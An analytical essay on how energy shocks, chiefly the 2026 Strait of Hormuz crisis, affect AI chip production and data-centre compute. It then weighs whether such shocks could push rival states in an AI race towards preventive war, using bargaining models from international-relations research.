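# Energy supply shocks as a source of instability in AI development races

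## How an energy shock reaches AI computing

An energy shock is a sudden loss of fuel or electricity supply, or a sudden jump in its price. Economists have long studied how such shocks affect inflation and growth, and historians how they affect foreign policy. They can also affect AI development, because companies train and run the most capable models on specialised chips, and both the chips and the factories that make them use a great deal of electricity. A fuel cutoff, a grid failure or an attack on power plants can therefore slow one developer and leave its rival untouched. Writers disagree about what follows. Some think shocks hardly matter because AI companies can pay more for power than almost anyone else, while others expect a loss that falls mainly on one side to push rivals towards conflict. Others argue that shared dependence on the same fuel and factories makes rivals careful,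 or that each side's ability to sabotage the other prevents conflict.

An AI race is a competition between states or companies in which each speeds up for fear that another will reach decisive AI capability first. The race depends heavily on compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. A developer with twice its rival's compute can train a larger model in the same time, or run twice as many experiments. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Still, how much compute each side has relative to its rival matters more than the total. A shock that takes a fifth of the compute from both sides gives neither an advantage, but one that takes a fifth from only one of two equal sides leaves the other with 25% more.

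### From fuel to data centre

The chain begins with fuel, and some fuels run out much faster than others. A nuclear reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, and a coal plant can keep weeks of supply on site. Gas is harder to store. Countries without enough pipelines buy it as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is cooled to a liquid for shipping and must be stored in costly insulated tanks. Their stocks tend to last weeks or, in Taiwan's case, days.

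Generation on a power grid has to match consumption from second to second. When too few power plants are running, the grid operator must reduce demand. It can use curtailment, in which a large electricity user cuts its consumption under an order or agreement, or it can black out whole districts.

AI computing first needs electricity at the fab, the factory that makes the chips. An advanced chip spends roughly three months there, going through hundreds of steps on machines that run day and night. Even a short power interruption can ruin the silicon wafers in progress. Other plants then package the processors with fast memory. Most of the world's leading-edge processors come from Taiwan and most of the fast memory from South Korea, and both places import nearly all their fuel.

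Data centres, where the chips run, also need electricity. Operators keep batteries and diesel generators for outages, usually enough for hours or a few days. Some also have on-site power, meaning generation built beside the data centre so that it depends less on the public grid. On-site power helps during a grid failure, but it does little during a gas cutoff if its generators burn gas.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, estimated that all data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projected use of about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, or growth of nearly 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

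A shock can enter this chain at sea, at the power plant, on the grid, or at the fab or data centre itself, as strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed in 2026. Its effect depends heavily on the fuel. The price of oil is a poor measure of the computing industry's exposure because rich countries generate little of their electricity from oil. More expensive crude affects AI mostly indirectly, through inflation, shipping costs and the diesel used for backup power. A gas shock affects power plants directly, and it can also reduce the supply of helium, which Qatar extracts at its gas plants and fabs use to cool wafers.

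### Price shocks and physical shortages

In a price shock, energy is still available at a higher price, and an AI company with expensive chips may well accept a doubled power bill and keep computing. In a physical shortage, some users can't get energy at any price, so a company whose grid has failed can't get power from it by offering to pay more.

The same event can raise prices for some buyers and leave others physically short of fuel. When the world loses some of its LNG supply, the price rises until some buyers stop purchasing and have to use another fuel or go without. Prior (2026), in *Japan Set To Reclaim Title Of World's Top LNG Importer*, reported that Chinese buyers had pulled back in 2026 at $28 per million British thermal units, the standard unit of heat in the gas trade, and that Japan was on course to overtake China as the largest importer. China can fall back on domestic coal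 and pipeline gas, while Japan has much less to fall back on. Saul Kavonic, an energy analyst at MST Financial, told Fortune that in Japan, "if the LNG doesn't arrive, the lights go off".

Governments can also turn high fuel prices into shortages. *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline* (Silver, 2026) describes how the threat of shortages in the spring led countries across Asia to ban exports and start rationing fuel. Under rationing, politics determines who gets fuel first, and a chip fab may rank above or below households. Silver found that six months into the war, the worst forecasts of power cuts and grounded flights had not quite come true, because extra production and large stockpiles had limited the damage. For most large economies, 2026 was therefore much more a price shock than a physical shortage, which makes it weaker evidence about what a true cutoff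 would do.

### Compute stock and compute flow

The compute stock is the chips already installed, and the compute flow is the new chips added each year. Call the stock K, the flow F, and the share of old chips that owners retire each year d. The stock a year later is then

K(next year) = (1 − d) × K + F

A power cut at a fab lowers F and so slows growth, while one at a data centre makes part of K unusable until the power returns.

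A hypothetical example illustrates how losing chip supply differs from losing power. Suppose a country starts the year with 100 units of compute, adds 100 more at a steady rate, and retires none. If its chip supply stops for the first three months, it ends the year with 175 units instead of 200 and does about 15% less computing over the year. If the chips keep coming but a quarter of its data-centre capacity loses power for those three months, it loses that capacity immediately. However, it does only about 5% less computing over the year and still ends with 200 units.

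Real cases would be more complicated. Chips already in packaging or in transit would delay the effects of a fab stoppage, and a fab that has lost its wafers needs time to refill its production line after power returns. Physical damage to a data centre could extend a three-month loss to years. A developer that believes its rival is weeks from a decisive model may care more about the first day's loss than the yearly total.

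The losses also fall on different parties. A blackout affects whoever has data centres on that grid, while a fab stoppage affects all of the fab's customers, wherever they are, but does not affect a rival with a separate supply of chips.

### The 2026 Hormuz crisis

The Strait of Hormuz is the narrow passage between Iran and Oman through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Before 2026, about 125 large commercial vessels used it on a typical day, carrying about 20% of the world's supply of crude oil and LNG, according to Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026). More than 80% of the oil went to Asia. The war that closed the strait had two rounds, separated by a broken truce.

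| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel begin an air war on Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fires on Israel and on US bases in the Gulf, and warns ships away from the strait. |
| 4 March | Iran declares the strait closed. Its forces attack merchant ships and lay mines. |
| 8 April | Iran and the United States begin a two-week ceasefire, with Pakistan as mediator. President Trump later extends it. |
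| 13 April | After talks in Islamabad fail, the US Navy blockades Iranian ports. |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. |
| 20 June | Iran says it has closed the strait again, citing Israeli strikes in Lebanon. |
| 8 July | The truce collapses after Iranian strikes on commercial ships and attacks by both sides. |
| Mid-July | The United States reimposes its blockade. |
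| July to early December | Intermittent fighting and attacks on tankers continue, while Gulf exports partly recover. |

Oil prices followed these turns closely. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, ended January near $71 a barrel, passed $100 on 8 March and peaked at $126. After the June memorandum, tankers that the war had trapped in the Gulf began to leave, and on 24 June Brent closed at $73.74, its lowest since before the war, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). On 23 July a single tanker crossed the strait and oil was back at $100, as gCaptain reported in *Hormuz Tanker Crossings Slip to Lowest in More Than Two Months* (2026). The autumn peak came on 30 October, when the expiring December contract settled at $117.64, the highest close since April, according to EconoTimes's *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid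 Oman Tanker Attack* (2026). Prices fell in November, the first monthly drop since June, because Gulf producers kept exporting under attack. On 2 December Brent stood at about $95, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

The amount of oil getting through is harder to establish, because many tankers crossed with their transponders off. On 24 August ship-trackers counted two tankers in the strait, but the tracking firm Vortexa estimated that day's oil flow at 5 million barrels and the weekly average at 6 to 7 million barrels a day, according to MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026). Traders also moved cargo from ship to ship in the Gulf of Oman, outside the strait. By October the IEA put the flow through Hormuz at 11.8 million barrels a day, nearly 60% of the prewar level of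 about 20 million, Waters reported in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. Yet EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported visible crossings at 6% of their prewar level in early December, a count that would have made the strait look almost shut.

The IEA called the recovery fragile and named diesel as its main concern, because attacks on Russian infrastructure had cut Russia's exports on top of the losses from the Gulf. Other estimates of the flow are higher than the IEA's. The tracking firm Kpler put it at around 14 million barrels a day in mid-October, counting transfers in the Gulf of Oman.

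LNG traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 92% between late 2025 and mid-2026, while oil flows fell by 77%, according to *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz* (Sassi, 2026), which uses data from the US Energy Information Administration and the shipping consultancy Clarksons Research. No LNG transits were recorded in late August. Sassi attributes the difference mostly to physical constraints. Saudi Arabia can send crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, and the world has a large and flexible fleet of oil tankers. Qatar's export plant at Ras Laffan has no route that avoids the strait, and LNG carriers are so valuable that war-risk insurance becomes prohibitively expensive. A few LNG cargoes did get out, including one that reached Pakistan on 10 September, the first known delivery on a Qatar-linked tanker since late July.

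By mid-September the war had removed 36 million tonnes of LNG from the market, according to Shell figures in MarineLink's *LNG Prices Projected to Spike; European Stocks Dwindle* (2026). That is a little under a tenth of a normal year's world trade. The European Union's gas stores were 67% full, a record low for the time of year. In October Asian spot prices reached their highest in almost four years. Asia's imports were still heading for a three-month high, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Asian Imports of LNG to Increase Despite Rising Costs* (2026), as buyers could still afford the higher prices.

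Europe then began to outbid Asian buyers. In early December it was paying the largest premium over Asian prices in four years, and gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026) forecast that American cargoes would keep going there. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan entered the winter competing with Europe for gas.

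## The view that AI can outbid everyone for energy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of making or running an AI chip, and the chips bring in a lot of revenue. Some therefore argue that energy shocks barely affect AI, because AI companies can keep paying after other buyers drop out. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) makes this case most fully. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the analysis on 10 April, two days after the first ceasefire, and called it tentative. Epoch assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed for many more months, and still expected little harm to the AI industry unless the war escalated dramatically. It rated the parts of the supply chain as follows.

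| Part of the supply chain | What could disrupt it | Risk from a long war | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf states | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
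| Investment money from the Gulf states | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

Epoch's optimism depends heavily on the first row. If Asian fabs had stopped, low risks elsewhere would have been little comfort.

### Energy as a share of costs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI processors, used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's consumption. Using the average industrial price, Epoch estimated the bill at about $3 billion, which it put at under 3% of TSMC's revenue. Revenue that year was about $90 billion, so the share was slightly over 3%. TSMC keeps about half its revenue as operating profit, so with chip prices unchanged, its power bill would have to rise about sixteenfold to wipe that profit out. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% when Epoch wrote.

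TSMC's customers can also afford to pay more for power. Suppose Nvidia, which designs most AI processors, sells one for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000 for it. If 3% of the suppliers' $10,000 goes to the fab's electricity, the power used to make the chip costs about $300. Doubling the price of power would add less than 1% to the price of the processor.

The sums for data centres are similar. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for over $15,000 a year. Power could therefore cost up to fifteen times as much before running the chip became unprofitable, or somewhat less after allowing for staff and repairs. The chip's purchase price doesn't affect this decision because the owner has already paid it. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) gives energy as half of a data centre's operating costs, which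 doesn't contradict Epoch because operating costs exclude the chips, the largest expense.

A company that hasn't yet bought its chips is in a weaker position. Epoch thought an energy crunch could raise the total cost of a new data centre in Europe or Asia by 10 to 20%, enough to stop some projects, especially those of smaller cloud companies with thin margins. It expected American projects to avoid this increase. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its LNG export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers couldn't get more of its gas by offering higher prices. In March, Semafor had predicted instead that exports to Europe and Asia would push up American energy prices. Epoch's argument is stronger in the short run, but it weakens as the country builds more terminals.

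### What a delay costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, extended the argument by asking what an AI company loses while it waits for power. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100s at more than 4,000 places across the continental United States. At each place they compared a grid connection, on-site gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current, and the other distributes direct current, which requires less equipment and reduces conversion losses.

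Engineers usually compare power sources by levelised cost, which is the total cost of building and running a source over its life divided by the electricity it delivers, with both discounted to present values. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of lost compute:

lost compute in a year = number of chips × idle hours × rent per chip-hour

speed-adjusted cost of energy = present value of (construction + running costs + lost compute) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

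The estimate uses a rent of $2.40 an hour, the market rate for an H100, because a company that cannot earn that much from a chip should rent it to someone else. At that rate, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year means losing $2.1 billion of compute. If the site draws about 100 megawatts on average, a year's electricity costs about $88 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-year delay therefore costs as much as 24 years of electricity.

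The grid was usually cheapest on ordinary levelised cost. Once the analysis counted the compute lost while waiting for power, the direct-current solar design became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, because the analysis assumed that a developer could build it in two years, compared with about four years for gas turbines and two and a half to five for a grid connection. With gas plants ready in three years, solar was still cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%. Solar's advantage in most of the country is that it can be built sooner, since solar power with enough batteries costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour even in sunny West Texas, against 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston.

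The size of that advantage depends on the assumption that the chips would otherwise be working. A developer that can postpone buying them, or install them somewhere else, loses much less than $2.40 an hour. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't yet on the market, and the model leaves out differences in local permitting. But in the median location, a chip-hour had to be worth only $1.61, less than the full rent, for solar to beat the grid.

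Newkirk and colleagues' figures give a good idea of how much AI companies could bid in an energy shock, though their study didn't model one. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 0.9 kilowatts on average, so at $2.40 an hour it earns about $2.60 per kilowatt-hour. At $28 per million British thermal units, the price that made Chinese buyers pull back from LNG, the fuel for a kilowatt-hour costs about 19 cents in a plant that turns half of the gas's heat into electricity. A data centre could pay that easily, while a utility selling to households at a regulated price could not.

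### Forecasts and outcomes in 2026

The war tested these claims within months. In mid-March, a Tom's Hardware headline warned that the blockade was days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry, but the article reported that the authorities had already secured fuel into May. The Daily Herald quoted Shawn Kim, who leads Asian technology research at Morgan Stanley, as saying that a closure "wouldn't automatically halt chip production" but could raise the cost of power and materials.

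The consultancy Oxford Economics expected a slower effect. Its *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) predicted that Taiwan would at first shield its fabs at the expense of households and other manufacturers, but that a sustained shortage would eventually cut chip production. The Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages* gives figures from a statistical estimate of how output responds to a sudden loss of LNG. Taiwan's industrial production falls by about 0.5% immediately, and chip production by roughly half as much. After six months, industrial production is about 0.7% below its normal path. Oxford Economics still thought the war was unlikely to derail Asia's AI-driven manufacturing boom.

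TSMC's sales reached a record NT$586.9 billion in October, 59.7% more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025*, 2026). Sales for the first ten months were up 43.3%, and the operating margin in the third quarter was 58.7% (黃, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, 2026). TSMC could not have achieved these results if the chip industry had been crippled.

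They are a much weaker test of the Oxford Economics forecast. A loss of half a percent would be undetectable in growth of more than 40%, and revenue rises with prices as well as output. The forecast's conditions also held only in part, because the closure was not continuous. The US energy secretary said shipments were near prewar levels in late June, according to The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026), and MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) describes a second recovery in September.

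Taiwan also found other supplies of gas. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that by April Taiwan's government had secured LNG for April and May and was completing its purchases for June. The country mainly experienced a price shock, which is the kind of shock Epoch's argument covers.

Helium came closer to a physical shortage. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's supply before the war, which took most of that off the market. Hsiao (2026) calculated in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025. The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) gives a lower figure, 69% of Taiwan's helium from the Gulf, and reports that spot prices rose 40 to 100% almost at once. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso announced price increases of over 30% from July, according to Chiang (2026) in *Nippon Sanso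 raises helium prices over 30%*.

Some of the remaining helium then became unavailable to foreign buyers at any price. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). By then the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), and paying more worked partly because this ally had helium to sell.

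Fabs kept running, and in November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had heard of no company closing its plants, though a supplier was rationing deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota. Epoch had expected chipmakers to outbid other users, and it cited an estimate that they consume about 24% of the world's helium. At that share, keeping every fab fully supplied after a 30% loss would mean cutting supply to all other users, a group that includes hospitals with MRI scanners, by about 40%, before counting inventories, recycling and extra production. The Asia Group found that smaller fabs in Malaysia and Vietnam were more exposed than TSMC because they have thinner margins and smaller reserves.

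Construction materials became more expensive. *Beyond Oil* (Ganapathy, 2026) reports that several Gulf aluminium smelters stopped work and that the blockade held up sulphur, which miners use to process copper. By late June aluminium cost 20 to 30% more than a year earlier. The Asia Group judged each increase manageable but worried about their combined effect on an industry already short of equipment. It cited an April Bloomberg report that about half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The cause was long waits for transformers and switchgear, which began before the war.

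Epoch's "medium" rating for planned data centres in Europe and Asia is the hardest to check, because developers abandon projects for many reasons. In June the Asia Group said cloud companies in both regions were accelerating construction, which is evidence against a wave of cancellations. But total spending could have grown even as smaller companies, the ones Epoch expected to suffer, gave up.

The effect on interest rates is clearer. Investors had expected the US Federal Reserve to cut rates in 2026, but it raised them by a quarter of a point in September. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* connected the decision to inflation from soaring energy prices, while Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*, described energy as only part of the cause. Many borrowers had planned for lower rates, so the increase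 since February understates the change for them. Yet when the Fed held its rate at between 3.75% and 4% in October, it called capital investment "robust", according to Rainey (2026), in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*. Epoch had acknowledged that severe effects on the wider economy could change its conclusions. By December the effects were not severe enough to change them, although the largest technology companies were spending about 90% of their operating cash flow on investment, leaving little to spare.

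Epoch worried most about Gulf money, but it was too pessimistic. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest their governments' savings, put nearly $54 billion into 108 deals in the first half of 2026, a record (Khan, 2026, *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments*). Nearly half went to the United States (Arab News, 2026, *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*). In October the funds were still on course for one of their most active years (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). These totals cover every industry, so they don't show how much went to AI.

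High oil prices probably helped. At $100 a barrel instead of January's $71, an exporter selling 60% of its normal volume still earns about 85% of its normal income. Gulf sovereign wealth funds can also sell other assets to invest in AI, though Epoch considered this risky. The pressure may come later, because the funds have a growing role at home, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. Epoch estimates that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI and that total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion, so even a sharp fall in Gulf investment would have limited effect.

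### When there is no energy to buy

The main objection to the outbidding view is that high margins help AI companies in a price shock but not in a physical shortage, when a grid operator disconnects users according to a plan instead of selling to the highest bidder. AI companies can bid high because their compute is worth much more than the electricity it uses, but this also makes a blackout very expensive for them. At $2.40 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 chips loses about $5.8 million of compute for each day without power.

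Epoch replied that governments would ration other users first. It expected chip fabs to rank highest among industrial customers in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's authorities did give chip plants priority after a gas supply failure in 2017 and a power plant failure in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily. Epoch also thought the United States might step in to keep Taiwan supplied with LNG.

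Protecting AI-related manufacturers from a power shortage adds little to everyone else's cuts at first. If Taiwan lost a fifth of its electricity, an equal cut would leave each user with 20% less. Sparing TSMC, which uses 8%, would raise the cut for everyone else to about 22%. Oxford Economics estimates that all AI-related manufacturing uses more than 20% of the state utility's output. Sparing that much would raise the cut for others to about 25%.

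Keeping the supply steady is the harder problem. A disturbance of milliseconds can ruin wafers, so a fab at the top of the priority list can still lose production on an unstable grid. It also needs gases, chemicals and spare parts from companies that may rank much lower. For these reasons, Oxford Economics expected the protection to weaken over time, but Taiwan's fuel shortage in 2026 never became severe enough to test it. A full blockade of Taiwan would test it, and Epoch conceded that a truly catastrophic energy crunch could interrupt chip production.

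Who gets scarce power also depends on politics. Governments in Taiwan and South Korea have strong reasons to protect fabs that support their economies, but a data centre that mostly serves foreign customers has a weaker claim. Household anger could weaken that claim further. The Asia Group warned that higher bills could sharpen public opposition to data centres.

AI companies don't usually bid for fuel themselves, even in a price shock. State-owned utilities in Taiwan and South Korea buy much of it, and Oxford Economics observed that these utilities have historically absorbed much of the cost of expensive gas when manufacturers kept producing. Both countries' utilities already have heavy debts. The outbidding view therefore depends on governments being willing to keep paying, as well as on the profits of TSMC and Nvidia.

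Epoch was also asking about the world's total compute, but a race depends on each side's share. It suggested that American data centres might eventually take over projects that Europe and Asia could no longer afford to power. The world total would then recover, but more of it would be in the United States, which a rival government could see as a loss.

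## The view that energy shocks push rivals towards conflict

When an energy shock takes compute from only one side of an AI race, it shifts the balance between them. Those who expect this to raise the danger of war draw on an older argument about why states attack when they expect to become weaker. According to that argument, one government may attack even if neither leader is reckless, both prefer peace, and each knows exactly how strong the other is.

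### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two hostile states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit a stronger position later. A rising state may offer generous terms and mean them, but its rival knows that no court can enforce them once the rising state is stronger. The rival may therefore launch a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects a worse balance of power later.

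Fearon argued that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, and that it need not fear invasion. One of his examples is the war for Kuwait, which Iraq had seized in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over the US economy, which relied on oil. Fearon sees the war as an attempt to keep Iraq from gaining that power.

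Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the size and speed of a shift in power matter most. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can keep adjusting their terms. Bargaining fails when power suddenly shifts by more than they would together save by avoiding war. An energy shock could cause such a shift, because it can change the balance of power within weeks, when that balance normally changes over years.

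A simple example shows where the limit lies. Suppose two states dispute a prize that is worth 1 today and V later. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and a later war with probability p − D. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and a war costs each side c whenever it happens. After the shift the rising state sets the terms, and it offers its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. The declining state compares two returns:

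return from war today = p × (1 + V) − c

best return from peace = 1 + (p − D) × V − c

The 1 in the second line is the whole of today's prize, the most that the rising state can hand over now. The costs are the same in both lines and cancel, so war pays better when

D × V > 1 − p

With even odds today (p = 0.5) and a future worth four times the present (V = 4), the results are as follows.

| | Power shifts by 10 points | Power shifts by 20 points |
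|---|---|---|
| War today | 2.5 − c | 2.5 − c |
| Today's whole prize | 1 | 1 |
| Expected later share | 1.6 − c | 1.2 − c |
| Best return from peace | 2.6 − c | 2.2 − c |
| Outcome | Peace | War |

The rising state can avoid war over a 10-point shift by conceding at least nine tenths of today's prize. With a 20-point shift, even the whole prize leaves the declining state 0.3 short of what it needs to accept peace. The rising state would promise the missing 0.3 later, since it would lose more in a war, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. Concessions can prevent war only for shifts of up to 12.5 points.

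Fearon's own model repeats the bargaining forever and counts each round as worth δ times the one before, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂, the declining state attacks when

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.8, the future is worth four times the present, as in the example. If war has no costs, the dividing line is again 12.5 points. If war cost the declining state as much as one round's entire prize, the line would rise only to 17.5 points.

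V matters a great deal in an AI race. If leaders think the future is worth 20 times the present, a shift of 2.5 points is enough to make war worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace much of the danger to a belief of this kind, that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader from getting it.

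### Expecting to lose access

Fearon and Powell take the shift in power as given, but the political scientist Dale Copeland offers a cause for it that fits fuel and chips closely. Liberal scholars have long held that trade keeps states peaceful because they would lose its benefits in a war. Realists reply that dependence makes states insecure because a rival can withhold vital goods. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) treats both views as plausible. In his trade-expectations theory, the outcome depends on what a state expects of future trade. A dependent state has good reason to stay peaceful if it expects its suppliers to keep selling, but it may fight to secure what it needs if it expects a cutoff.

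Copeland counts both the gains from trade and the costs of adjusting to its loss. Suppose trade brings a state 10 a year and losing it would cost 30 a year. If the state thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, the relationship is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6. If it thinks the chance is 60%, the relationship is worth −6, even though nobody has cut off any trade.

An energy shock could therefore affect a government's policy even after fuel supplies resume. A state that has seen one strait close may expect the next closure to last longer, or suspect that a rival would arrange it. According to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, a review of a later book in which Copeland discusses American rivalry with China and Russia, leaders adopt harder policies when they expect trade restrictions to cause long-term economic and military decline and fear that decline more than escalation.

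Copeland tested the theory against 40 conflicts among major powers. The weak point is that expectations are hard to measure. A historian who knows that a war followed may find pessimistic expectations more easily than one who doesn't.

### Temporary and lasting shocks

Which side is tempted to attack depends on how long the shock lasts. Consider two evenly matched rivals, one of which loses much of its data-centre power for a year. Suppose this raises the unharmed side's chance of winning a conflict from 50% to 65%, and that the chance will return to 50% as the power comes back. The unharmed side now expects its position to get worse. In the formula, p is 0.65 and D is 0.15. With V at 4, D × V is 0.6, well above the 0.35 threshold above which peace fails, so the unharmed side has a reason to attack before its rival recovers.

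A lasting shock instead tempts the harmed side to fight. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of compute and add 100 a year, and one of them permanently loses its supply of chips. If neither retires any chips, the harmed side has 100 units to its rival's 200 after one year and 300 after two, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third and then to a quarter. If it is ever going to fight over the lost supply, its chances are best immediately, while the two sides are still level.

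If V is 4 and the odds are even before the shock, a temporary shift must exceed 10 points to make war worthwhile, and a lasting shift must exceed 12.5. The temporary shift is slightly more dangerous because the side deciding whether to attack is stronger when it decides. But the unharmed side must also be able to plan and finish an attack before the power returns, and most blackouts last hours or days. Only a long fuel blockade, or damage that takes many months to repair, would leave enough time.

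A loss that has already happened in full gives the harmed side little reason for a preventive attack, because waiting does not worsen its position. Waiting does worsen its position if compute helps to produce more compute or better algorithms. A side that lost its data centres last month would then keep falling behind, even if it suffered no more damage.

The length of the shock also affects which promises could keep the peace. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They found this hardest when rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain such power. A penalty that would deter a broken promise today may look trivial to a much richer country, and the leaders who made the promise may leave office. If rivals expect the lead to be temporary, the promise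 only has to hold until they catch up. That helps to calm a state waiting for its energy supply to recover, but it does not reduce its rival's temptation to act in the meantime.

Fearon noted another remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers once did this by allowing their neighbours compensating gains in territory. After an energy shock, the unharmed side could offer fuel, chips or time in its data centres. Chips would be the most convincing offer, because the giver can withdraw data-centre access at any time but can't easily take back hardware. But they would permanently strengthen a rival to deal with what may be a temporary problem.

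The Hormuz crisis of 2026 barely tested this argument. TSMC kept producing at a record pace, so no large amount of compute moved from one side to the other, and under the argument, rivals face no pressure to attack when D is close to zero.

### Preventive attack in the AI race

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI, though few discuss energy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND considers preventive attack the most likely way for the race to cause a war. His list of possible targets includes power plants and transmission lines as well as chip factories, data centres and researchers. Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, warns that a state may feel compelled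 to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, diagram how a country's AI power depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Plentiful chips allow growth only until electricity or water runs short. A country can build up each of these inputs at home, but a rival can try to degrade them, and an arms race gives it a motive to do so. The diagram has no numbers attached, and Clancy and Naugle present its dynamics as hypotheses. It shows where a rival could apply pressure but doesn't estimate how likely a rival is to do so.

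Researchers who have tried to judge the likelihood of war tend to think it low. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that war is improbable in absolute terms. They found that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly, which suggests that the greater danger may come from the leader. A state spared by a temporary energy shock is in a similar position, since it holds a lead that it expects to lose. The comparison is loose, though, because a few months of extra compute is worth much less than a monopoly on AGI.

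### Chip controls and the 1941 oil embargo

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, to varying degrees, since 2022. These controls can be compared to the American oil embargo of 1941, which came a few months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Copeland's theory implies the same danger, because an export control leads its target to expect worse access to a vital good.

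Chips differ from oil in ways that weaken the analogy. A navy burns its oil, so an embargo sets a date by which it must stop operating, whereas chips work for years. If a country could get no new chips and retired a fifth of its remaining stock each year, 64% of the original stock would still be running after two years. Its rival would be far ahead by then, but falling behind in this way doesn't create a deadline. China also makes some AI chips itself.

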